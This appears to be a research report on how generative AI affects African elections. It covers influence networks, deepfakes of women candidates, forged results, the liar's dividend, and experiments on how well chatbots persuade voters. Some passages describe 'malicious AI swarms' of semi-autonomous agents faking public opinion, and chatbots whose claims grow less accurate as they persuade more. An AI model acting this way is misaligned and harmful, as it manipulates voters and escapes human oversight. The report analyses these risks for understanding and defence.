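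Posting in volume has not drawn much of an audience in the cases exposed so far. The 171 Ghanaian accounts that NewsGuard found on X used AI and posted for months with almost no moderation, yet few outsiders responded to them. This is weaker evidence about TikTok, because X gives more weight to an account's existing following. The "Stop News" operation posted 56 videos on TikTok without attracting much of a following, but 56 videos is not a large volume.

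AI's ability to write in languages that few moderators read gives some additional support to the argument for a larger AI effect. This ability matters most for foreign operators who have no speakers of their own. But in South Africa, English hate speech got through moderation almost as easily as Zulu hate speech, so an operator has little reason to switch to Zulu except to reach the voters who read it.

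### What would separate the two views

The two views lead to opposite predictions about where AI helps most. The table uses invented numbers to show how many real people might see the same $1,000 campaign under strict and weak moderation, with and without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI, if it mainly evades filters | With AI, if volume brings exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict moderation | 20,000 | 60,000 | 25,000 |
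| Weak moderation | 100,000 | 105,000 | 250,000 |

If AI mainly helps a campaign evade filters, it adds 40,000 viewers under strict moderation and 5,000 under weak moderation. If posting more content brings more exposure, AI adds 5,000 viewers under strict moderation and 150,000 under weak moderation. In both cases more people see the campaign where moderation is weak, so the test is whether AI adds more viewers there than under strict moderation.

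A platform could answer this question from its own records, which show when it removed each post and how many people saw it. It could compare AI-assisted networks with networks that recycle old material, both in languages where it has many moderators and in languages where it has few. A change in staffing would be even more useful. If the volume argument is right, hiring 50 Hausa moderators should reduce the audience for AI-assisted networks in Hausa by more than the audience for other networks.

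Outsiders would struggle to do this. Twitter began charging researchers for data in 2023, and the cheapest plan suitable for one African study cost $5,000 a month for a million posts or interactions, according to *Harnessing social media influencers or using X ads to combat misinformation?* (Bandiera, Barrutia and colleagues, 2024). Collecting 200 million at that rate would take more than 16 years and cost $1 million.

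### Bans by AI companies

AI companies now provide a second check by banning customers who use their models for influence operations. They can act before the content reaches a platform, and they can see evidence that a platform can't, such as a request for 30 admiring comments to publish under different names.

This partly makes up for the platforms' weak moderation in African languages. An operator in Saint Petersburg who wants posts in Hausa will probably write the instructions in Russian or English, so an investigator can see what the posts are for without reading Hausa. The company can also see text that a customer plans to send through WhatsApp, where moderators can't read it.

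The company usually can't see who receives the content or whether anyone believes it. It also has to guess users' intentions, because a party's official campaign and a covert one might ask for very similar slogans. It sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different parts of the work.

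An operator banned from one model can switch to another, so a ban hurts it only to the extent that the best replacement is worse and switching is inconvenient. For short political posts, the replacement may be almost as good, since small open-weight models can already write them. The Rwandan network and DigitSol's Ghanaian pages both kept publishing after OpenAI banned their accounts.

Bans may do more good through the information they produce. Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed the invented scholar Manuel Godsin, and an AI company can tell a platform which accounts posted its model's text, though the platform still has to remove those accounts.

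Bans could also help measure uplift. If a network lost access to AI for a few weeks and its audience stayed the same, AI was probably not adding much. Investigators would first have to confirm that the operators had not switched to another model.

### Do corrections help?

Fact-checking has the same distribution problem as propaganda. Bandiera and colleagues point out that corrections usually appear after a false claim has peaked, and that they spread much less widely. According to The Standard's *How Kenya's election misinformation spreads faster than facts* (2026), Kenya had one of Africa's most developed fact-checking networks in 2022, but false claims still spread faster than corrections.

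People can learn from corrections that do reach them. *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, by Jeremy Bowles and colleagues, describes an experiment in South Africa that delivered regular fact-checks over WhatsApp for six months, as text messages or podcasts. Participants became better at recognising false claims that were new to them, and short text messages worked best. This is encouraging for AI-made content, because people can apply the skill to claims that no fact-checker has reviewed. But the researchers recruited the participants and encouraged them to pay attention, which a fact-checker can't do for a whole electorate.

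Bandiera and colleagues designed a larger experiment with Africa Check to test whether corrections work under more ordinary conditions. They recruited 302 people in Kenya and South Africa with modest followings on Twitter, mostly journalists and activists. A random half received a media literacy video and a fact-check to share each week for eight weeks. They got small payments for their time and data, whether or not they posted anything. The other half agreed not to share Africa Check's material.

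The team also sent the same content as adverts to some followers, chosen at random from both halves, to test whether a familiar person is a better messenger than an advert. The study mainly measures what followers do on Twitter, such as whether they share fewer dubious posts and more reliable news, so it doesn't depend on people describing their own habits.

Even delivering the material was difficult. The researchers found 2,041 suitable accounts, but Africa Check considered only about 150 of them good ambassadors, so the team had to relax its criteria. Twitter showed the adverts to 50% of the intended followers in one phase and 75% in another. The people who saw the content may also have needed it least, since followers of journalists and activists probably already know more about misinformation than most users.

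By August 2024 the team had published its plan but had not yet run any of the analyses. The results should show whether fact-checks change what people share when nobody pays them to read. Testing whether AI-made fakes are harder to correct than ordinary ones would also require comparing corrections of both on the same theme.

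## Can AI-made content do harm without changing votes?

Even a perfect correction can't undo all the harm a fake does. A woman who gives up her candidacy because of a fake sexual video is out of the race, whether or not voters believed the video. Forged results can set off violence, politicians can dismiss real recordings as AI-made, and fake supporters can mislead journalists or intimidate critics. These harms can happen without anyone changing their mind about a candidate, so experiments that measure vote choice would not detect them.

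### Fakes that target women in politics

Nyamwire and Iyer (2026) wrote *The Evolving Role of Deepfakes in Shaping Gendered Disinformation* for Pollicy, a Ugandan technology and research organisation. The study collects cases from recent elections in Uganda, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Tanzania. Partner groups in each country monitored social media for false or demeaning content about women in politics.

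The clearest AI cases come from Uganda. One viral video put the face of a young woman seeking a youth seat in parliament on someone else's body, in a compromising situation. Her supporters called it a deepfake, while critics claimed she had leaked it herself for publicity. In May 2025 a clip spread on TikTok in which a cloned voice of the Speaker of Parliament criticised the president's apology to the Buganda kingdom. A university student pleaded guilty to making and sharing the clip, which appeared days before the Speaker collected nomination forms for a senior post in the ruling party. She needed the goodwill of the president and the party, so the clip could have hurt her without reaching many ordinary voters.

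In Tanzania, someone added AI-generated speech to real 2021 footage of President Samia Suluhu Hassan at the United Nations. The altered video made her seem to praise Larry Madowo, a CNN journalist who had reported on killings by Tanzanian security forces, and to offer him her daughter in marriage.

Most of the other attacks apparently needed no AI. In Cameroon, people accused women candidates of embezzlement and affairs with senior officials, and criticised them for their clothes or for being single. In Côte d'Ivoire, people attached invented statements to a picture of a former first lady running for president, and mocked another candidate's appearance. Two of the Tanzanian examples were old protest videos from Kenya and Nepal and had little to do with gender.

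The study describes about 11 incidents in some detail, and only three clearly involved AI. It reports that one woman, a Cameroonian entrepreneur, left a race to escape online abuse, but nothing in the account suggests that any of the abuse was AI-made.

AI could matter more for intimidating women candidates than for persuading voters. Making a convincing sexual fake used to require editing skill, but now it takes only a few photographs. Most propaganda has limited effect because few people pay attention to it, but a sexual fake can frighten a candidate even if only she and her family see it. However, starting a rumour about an affair takes even less effort, and nobody has shown that fakes drive out women who would have withstood rumours.

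Nyamwire and Iyer think that deepfakes target women more often than men, but acknowledge that they lack systematic data by gender. Their partners were looking for attacks on women, so they would have missed many attacks on men. A better study would randomly sample men and women who considered seeking a party's nomination, and ask what attacks they faced and whether they withdrew. Sampling from the final list of candidates would leave out anyone who had already given up.

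### Forged results and false announcements

Nigeria will elect its president and National Assembly on 16 January 2027, and governors and state assemblies on 6 February. Joash Amupitan, who chairs the Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC), fears AI fakes including videos of officials announcing results, cloned voices ordering the manipulation of voting devices, letters postponing the election, and altered result sheets (Innocent, 2026). He has also warned that AI tools can spread confusion about voting procedures (Suleiman, 2026). INEC fears that such content could discourage people from voting or trigger panic and communal violence (allAfrica, 2026).

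Nigerians have good reason to believe a letter postponing an election. INEC delayed the 2015 vote by six weeks, and in 2019 it announced a postponement only hours before polls were due to open. A party could send a fake letter only to its rival's strongholds. The rival would lose votes if its supporters believed the letter and stayed at home on election day, even if they still preferred its candidate.

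AI adds little to a forged letter, which needs only a copied letterhead. Forged statements circulated before Nigeria's 2023 election, and some false claims reached mainstream media, according to a Reuters report cited by allAfrica. AI helps more with faking voices, because few forgers could imitate a particular official before it existed. It would also let forgers respond within minutes to an unexpected delay in the count. That speed matters mainly after the polls close, since they could prepare a postponement letter weeks ahead.

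INEC has set up an AI division and begun using software to find discrepancies in result records before officials validate them, though humans must still audit every check. The software may catch errors in INEC's own records, but it can't stop forged result sheets from spreading on WhatsApp. Publishing the genuine sheets quickly would help more, because people could compare them with the forgeries. INEC had promised to post polling-station sheets online in 2023, but the presidential ones appeared late.

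Amupitan's list describes possible threats, and nobody appears to have counted fake election results made with AI in any African election. Nyamwire and Iyer mention fabricated results circulating around Cameroon's 2025 election but do not say that AI produced them. False claims of victory spread in Kenya in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

Amupitan considers the loss of trust in genuine results a greater danger than belief in any one fake. AI fakes could reduce that trust, but so can bad administration, as the fall in trust after the Kenyan commission's truthful text messages suggests. An electoral commission also has an interest in blaming AI for distrust that its own conduct may have caused. Researchers could separate the two causes with an experiment about a fictional election. Before seeing the official result, some participants would see a forgery made with AI, others would see one made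 by hand, and a control group would see neither. Researchers would also vary how well officials ran the election, which would show whether AI forgeries or bad administration damages trust more.

### Dismissing real recordings as fake

When people know that AI can imitate a voice, a politician caught on tape can claim that the recording is AI-generated. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

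The best-documented African case began in Nigeria around the start of April 2023, weeks after the presidential election. In a leaked phone call, Peter Obi, the Labour Party's candidate, seemed to call the election a "religious war" and ask Bishop David Oyedepo to help him win Christian votes. Arise News' *Peter Obi Debunks ‘Yes Daddy Audio’ + Oyedepo Denies Campaigning For Politicians* reports that Obi's party called the clip a forgery. Some supporters said it was a deepfake. But The ICIR's *Obi’s camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation* reports that Kenneth Okonkwo, a campaign spokesman, defended it as a private conversation in which Obi asked for help reaching voters.

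PRNigeria (2023) found no sign of deepfake technology in the recording. It also confirmed that Obi had been in Onitsha, where the speaker says he is. But Obi had tweeted this, so a forger could have known it. The Daily Trust column *A nation with daddy issues* cites a test by the detection service Deepware that found no AI generation or alteration. Detectors make mistakes, so Okonkwo's statement is probably the best evidence that the recording is genuine. Nobody appears to have measured whether the denials worked. The denials also did not depend on AI, since politicians could always call a recording forged.

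Dismissing real recordings as AI fakes may be common in Zimbabwe. *Has AI now created a world of fake or unreliable evidence?* (Mbofana, 2026) says that prominent people caught in leaked recordings almost always blame voice cloning. The opinion article doesn't establish that any of the recordings is real, so some of the denials may be true.

In Gabon, the president's critics doubted a real video. President Ali Bongo had suffered a stroke in 2018, and his New Year's address looked so strange that a political rival called it a deepfake. Forensic analysis found no manipulation, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves*. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reports that soldiers who attempted a coup a week after the address cited the video's oddness as proof that something was wrong with Bongo.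 They could have concluded that from a genuine video of a sick man, so suspicion of AI may have contributed little to the coup attempt.

In Tanzania, security forces violently suppressed protests around the October 2025 election, and CNN broadcast evidence of killings. A government spokesman called CNN's report slanderous and part of an "information warfare" campaign, according to The Chanzo (2025). In April 2026 a government-appointed commission reported at least 518 deaths. It said some widely shared images were authentic and others had been manipulated with AI, according to Africanews' *Tanzania opposition rejects commission report into election violence* (2026). Opposition groups say thousands died and call the commission's report a cover-up.

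The commission examined 450 still images and 880 videos (Christopher 2026, *Commission identifies five root causes of Oct 29 election violence*). It traced some pictures to Kenya and Gaza, and said people had used AI to enlarge crowds or change backgrounds (The Citizen, *Inquiry commission addresses Tanzania's election fatalities and viral images debate*). Africa Check also found that one clip of a Tanzanian police officer was probably an AI-altered version of a Reuters photograph (allAfrica).

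But there was also strong evidence of killings. The Centre for Information Resilience, a British investigative organisation, analysed 185 pieces of digital evidence. It verified large piles of bodies and repeated use of live ammunition, and identified possible mass graves in satellite images (The Standard's *More than 500 killed in Tanzania poll violence*). The commission visited one alleged mass grave, at Kondo in Dar es Salaam, and consulted satellite experts, but said it could not substantiate the claim (The Citizen's *Commission dismisses mass grave claims in Kondo, Kunduchi* (2026)).

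The commission accepted that some of the footage was real, so this is not a simple case of the liar's dividend. But saying that "some" images are fake makes it easy for the government's supporters to dismiss any particular video. Publishing a verdict on each image, with reasons, would make that much harder.

AI helps politicians deny real recordings mainly by making people think fakes are more common. Guilty and innocent politicians both deny incriminating recordings, so a listener learns almost nothing from a denial alone. With no other information, a listener who thinks one in 20 leaked recordings is fake should be 95% confident that a new one is genuine, but only 50% confident if they think half are fake. The liar's dividend can therefore grow even if fakes are rare, and frequent warnings about deepfakes could increase it.

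*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) provides some experimental evidence, though not from Africa, that politicians may benefit from dismissing genuine audiovisual material as fake. To measure what AI adds, an African experiment would need to compare the excuse "AI made this" with older ones, such as "my opponents edited this".

### Faking mass support

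Tanzania also shows how people can fake public opinion with little AI. Piga Firimbi's *Suluhu, Power and Post-Election Propaganda* documents about 30 hashtags and keywords that accounts used in late 2025 to blame protesters for the violence or call reports of killings fake. #RejectCNNLies appeared in some 3,200 posts, but only 105 were original, and the rest were reposts and replies. An influencer who had worked on similar campaigns said those campaigns paid around 500 Kenyan shillings (about $4) a post, or sometimes not much more than that for ten. The accounts shared at least one AI-generated picture attacking Madowo, but for this hashtag AI could have saved the organisers only the work of writing 105 posts.

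A careful journalist would notice the thousands of reposts. AI could replace them with thousands of different comments from accounts that appear to belong to real people, which would look much more like public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues call the most advanced version of this a malicious AI swarm, which they define as a group of AI agents that work towards a shared influence goal with some independence from human operators. The agents keep partly stable identities or roles, share information and adapt to what happens.

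Ordinary bots repost messages on a fixed schedule. A swarm's agents could instead remember earlier conversations, answer critics, divide up the work and abandon an argument that wasn't succeeding. Under this definition, neither a flood of AI-written posts nor a person running fake accounts with ChatGPT is a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues describe four levels of AI use, and the African operations exposed so far appear to belong in the first two:

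| Level | What happens | African example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | People use AI to write, translate or vary messages | "Stop News" |
| Coordinated fake personas | Accounts keep different identities, but people direct them | The network of fake Congolese news outlets |
| Adaptive campaign | Agents change messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision | None documented |
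| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change their intermediate goals and reassign tasks | None documented |

Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence of autonomous swarms operating at scale, and they treat the fourth level as speculative. They expect teams of people and AI to appear before fully autonomous swarms do. Models still perform unevenly in African languages, so operators need local people to make messages convincing. The same weakness makes automated moderation less reliable, so it does not clearly favour operators or moderators.

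Their two case studies are therefore about vulnerability to swarms, and neither documents a swarm in action. They chose Mali because they thought AI manipulation could do especially serious harm there. The army, Tuareg-led movements, the jihadist group JNIM and foreign governments already compete online to explain the war, and journalists struggle to check their claims. In one survey, about 68% of Malian journalists and media professionals said they were concerned about censorship or censored themselves. Five hundred convincing fake accounts would equal less than 1% of the 56,505 Malian accounts researchers found in a snapshot of Twitter, but they could still dominate a hashtag, as the 464 Rwandan accounts nearly did.

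Ethiopia's government has much more capacity to organise propaganda, including a "media army", paid activists and influencers, and supporters abroad. During the civil war of 2020 to 2022, pro-government accounts portrayed the Tigray People's Liberation Front as a threat to the country's existence and Western criticism as neo-colonial. More recently, AI-made images, videos, voices and music have promoted Ethiopia's campaign for access to the Red Sea, and former officials have shared some of them. AI could make this system cheaper, but a government that already has many people posting for it may gain less from it than a small armed group in Mali.

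Low internet access limits how many people a swarm could reach directly. But Schroeder and colleagues argue that the connected minority includes many of the journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders who shape what everyone else hears. An editor who mistakes a fake majority on X for public opinion could report it on the radio, where listeners couldn't inspect the accounts behind it and might never see a correction posted online. Election observers could make the same mistake as the editor.

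This is a good reason not to dismiss operations just because they reach few people. But it depends on journalists being fooled, and the case studies do not measure how often that happens. Researchers could show some reporters a simulated fake majority on a policy, ask all the reporters to estimate public support for that policy, and compare their estimates with a representative survey. A similar test could show whether critics become less willing to speak. Paid attacks by human operators already drove some Kenyan activists off Twitter in 2021.

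### Do incumbents gain most?

The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* argues that rulers can use AI to inflate their popularity and drown out scrutiny. Its main example is Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup. Hundreds of fake clips show pop stars and Donald Trump endorsing him. The paper also names Rwanda's government and Sudan's Rapid Support Forces as early users of AI propaganda.

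One Facebook version of a speech Traoré apparently never gave had 626,000 likes, according to Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake*, far more than the AI networks in Ghana or Rwanda are known to have received. The Institute acknowledges that the largest number of posts building up his image often come from outside Burkina Faso, and it does not show that his government made them. These posts can't currently help him win an election, because his government has banned political parties and abolished the electoral commission. But they may improve his reputation abroad or make Burkinabe critics feel outnumbered.

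The other examples are mixed. Paul Kagame was going to win in Rwanda with or without AI. The Rapid Support Forces are fighting Sudan's army-led government, so they are challengers rather than incumbents. In Ghana, two AI-assisted networks supported the governing party's candidate, Mahamudu Bawumia, and he lost. A fake "leaked" recording that showed signs of AI also targeted him, according to PolitiFact. Fakes attacked the ruling party in South Africa and the president in Tanzania, so incumbents are often targets too.

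Incumbents have a clearer advantage when they want to discredit evidence. Tanzania's government had cut off the internet, kept foreign journalists out and appointed the commission that judged the images. An opposition party can call a recording fake, but it can't do any of those things. Governments had these powers long before generative AI, which gave Tanzanian officials one more way to explain away footage they would probably have disputed anyway.

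## How persuasive are AI chatbots in experiments?

A chatbot can answer a voter's objections, unlike the posts, articles and recordings that the operations and fakes covered so far mostly relied on. In experiments, a chatbot conversation of about ten minutes shifts opinions by several points, usually more than an advert or a skilled person does. These results are the best evidence that AI could make political persuasion much more effective, but the participants had agreed to talk and were paid for their time.

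### Chatbots that campaign for a candidate

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), tested chatbots before national elections in three countries. In the United States, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They then chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. The researchers gave these answers to a chatbot they had randomly assigned to argue for Harris or for Trump. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, participants rated their preference again.

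Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that, in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts.

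The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with her chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with his.

The effects were much larger among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Waldron reports shifts of about 10 points among opposition voters. The study's supplementary tables show a gap of almost the same size between everyone who talked to one candidate's chatbot and everyone who talked to the rival's. That gap combines two opposite effects, so a party would gain less if it were the only one using a chatbot. In Canada, the share choosing the Conservative Pierre Poilievre was 9.8 points higher among people who talked to his chatbot than among those who talked to the one for his Liberal rival, Mark Carney. Compared with the same people's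 answers before the conversation, support for Poilievre rose 7.2 points among those who talked to his chatbot, and support for Carney rose 5.0 points among those who talked to his.

One possible reason for the difference between countries is that Americans already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs fits this explanation. Among people without strong views, support was 23 points higher after the chatbot argued for the measure than after it argued against it. The Ugandan candidate videos also seemed to help lesser-known challengers more than incumbents.

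More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered the questions again. On average, about a third of the change in their preferences had lasted. A direct comparison between people who had talked to different chatbots showed about a quarter of the original effect on candidate preference, which could be due to chance. The share choosing Harris was still 3.0 points higher among those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot (95% interval 0.4 to 5.5), but there was no such difference for Trump.

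### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three much larger experiments to look for what causes this effect. In total, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

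Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had different post-training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted was most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Small groups might therefore be able to build a persuasive chatbot cheaply, although the model that picked the replies here was a version of GPT-4o.

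Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

Lin and colleagues tested the same idea by telling some chatbots not to use facts. The gap between rival chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland, which suggests that facts matter. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, point out that such a ban might make a model worse at conversation in general. They told newer models to use facts, which made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive but cut the effect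 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 percentage points to 11.

Chatbots' claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the British experiments, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

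Inaccuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. This suggests that lying gives a chatbot no special advantage, but a campaign that cares only about winning still has little reason to correct the errors.

### Personal data adds little

In the British experiments, personalisation made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive, adding 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). Cambridge Analytica had told potential clients that data on individuals make messages much more persuasive. The researchers tried three methods of personalisation, and none added more than one point. The most elaborate used people's attitudes, demographic details and political leanings to train the model that picked the chatbot's replies.

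Other experiments also found no clear evidence that personalizing messages makes them more persuasive. When Lin and colleagues withheld personal information from some of the Polish chatbots, the effect fell by 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that microtargeted AI messages were not clearly more persuasive to Americans than a generic one.

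Earlier work found more support for microtargeting. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), participants rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology. But people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds.

These tests mainly measure the value of knowing about someone before the conversation starts. A chatbot with no prior data can still respond to what the person says, so it may learn the most useful information as they talk. That would make voter profiles less valuable, but it would also mean that a campaign without good data could still use a persuasive chatbot.

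### Compared with adverts and written messages

Most of the figures so far compare a chatbot against no persuasion or against a rival chatbot, so they don't measure marginal uplift.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with a chatbot to a cheaper alternative, a persuasive 200-word message written by AI, which some participants read instead. Conversations moved people 2.9 points more than the message with GPT-4o and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5. This implies that the message moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much as a conversation did.

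A person could probably have written a message as persuasive as the chatbot's. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies of older models and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a type of material that real campaigns use, a 30-to-60-second video. The video argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Among Americans recruited in August 2025, it raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with one of four chatbots raised support by 20.3. The chatbots' uplift over the video was 6.8 points, and the video again had two-thirds of the chatbots' effect.

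The researchers had planned a similar comparison on the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video advert with a blank page. They instead took the advert's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it, which gave an estimate of 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. A second experiment, in November 2025, included newer models but no advert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8.

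The advert's result is also a reason for caution about survey experiments. Joshua Kalla, one of the researchers, co-wrote the 2017 analysis that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising in American general elections at zero. The two findings don't contradict each other, because supporting a policy in a survey differs from choosing a president. But if an advert can move opinion by 13.5 points in a survey while adverts generally hardly change votes in real elections, a chatbot's 20-point effect could also be much smaller in a real election.

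### Compared with expert human persuaders

The most demanding test of uplift compares AI with people who are skilled at the same task. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy positions that all the persuaders would argue for, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. British participants then had a text conversation with either a debater or an AI model, without being told which.

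The researchers also tested ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and professional canvassers as persuaders. The table shows how far each group shifted opinions on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
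| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead of 4.6 points over the debaters is based on AI conversations pooled from three experiments. The lead was 6.0 points in the experiment in which the debaters first took part. Coaching had 43 of the debaters spend about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. After this they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness could be due to chance.

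The AI normally replied with 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

The AI was no more persuasive than a trained debater when both used 50 words, so its advantage came from producing far more words in the same time. A campaign might get some of this advantage without AI by giving its staff a library of long, prepared answers. The experiment didn't allow this, because its software blocked copying and pasting and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply.

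AI's total effect in the pooled data was about 12.9 points. A campaign with a team of champion debaters would gain only about a third of that by switching to AI, while a campaign whose volunteers are like the ordinary people in the study would gain nearly two-thirds. Both comparisons are per conversation, so they leave out cost and a chatbot's ability to talk to thousands of people at once.

Most of the effect disappeared with time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between AI and the human persuaders was still 1.5 points. Campaigns can talk to voters much less than ten months before an election, and in the 2025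 British experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

### What a paid survey leaves out

The biggest uncertainty is how many voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot. Rand calls getting people to engage a high bar. The British participants could have earned their fee with two exchanges but stayed for seven, which shows that people may keep talking once they start. But they had already signed up for a survey, whereas voters can ignore an unexpected message from a party.

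As an example with invented numbers, suppose a party messages a million voters, 2% of them have a full conversation with its chatbot, and 5% of those switch to the party. The party gains 1,000 votes, or one for every thousand people it messaged. Getting 4% of voters to talk to the chatbot would gain as many votes as making it twice as persuasive.

Most of these experiments also expose participants to only one side. In Canada, each participant talked to only one chatbot. If both parties had reached the same voters and the effects had offset each other, Poilievre's gain of 7.2 points and Carney's of 5.0 would have left a net shift of about 2 points toward Poilievre. Real voters also hear from friends, journalists and rival parties, and Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that voters can avoid sources they don't want to hear.

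Voters might also be warier of a chatbot if they knew a party was running it. According to the supplement to the study by Lin and colleagues, the American participants were told the AI was neutral, but according to the press release reproduced in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew it would try to persuade them. The supplement is probably more reliable because it describes the procedure in more detail. If it is right, the American results may overstate how persuasive an openly partisan chatbot could be.

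The participants in the main experiments all lived in the United States, Canada, Poland or Britain, and the British studies required fluent English. Even among these fairly rich countries, the effect on candidate preference was more than twice as large in some as in others, so the effect in one electorate poorly predicts the effect in another.

### Do people act on what a chatbot tells them?

The earlier experiments measured only what people said they thought, but chatbots can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Signing meant opening a separate website, entering a name and email address, and submitting the form. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed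 by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Telling the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. With only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate link between changing opinions and getting signatures. Still, the result makes it risky to estimate votes from changes on an attitude scale.

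Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition's cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. A party might therefore gain more by using a chatbot to turn out its own supporters than to convert its opponents. The American election experiment also suggests this, since each chatbot raised the stated chance of voting among its own candidate's supporters by 2 to 3 points, even though most had already put it at 100%.

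The petition experiments did not compare AI with human canvassers, but the debating study did, in a test with real money. Participants talked to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This is good evidence that AI can change behaviour more than human persuaders can, because the comparison was with professionals working for a cause they knew well.

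About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Signing a petition or giving away part of a bonus also takes only a moment and can be done right after the conversation, while a voter may have to remember for weeks and then travel to a polling station. This would be less of a problem for a chatbot that reminds supporters to vote on the eve of an election than for one that tries to win over opponents a month earlier.

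## Would chatbot persuasion work on African electorates?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a chatbot tried to change how Africans vote. The effects could be larger or smaller in Kenya or Ghana than those measured in the United States, Canada, Poland and Britain, and there are reasons to expect either.

### Why the effect could be larger

Chatbots should have more influence where voters know little, as the American experiment on psychedelic drugs suggested. Voters in the Metaketa trials knew almost nothing about their politicians' records.

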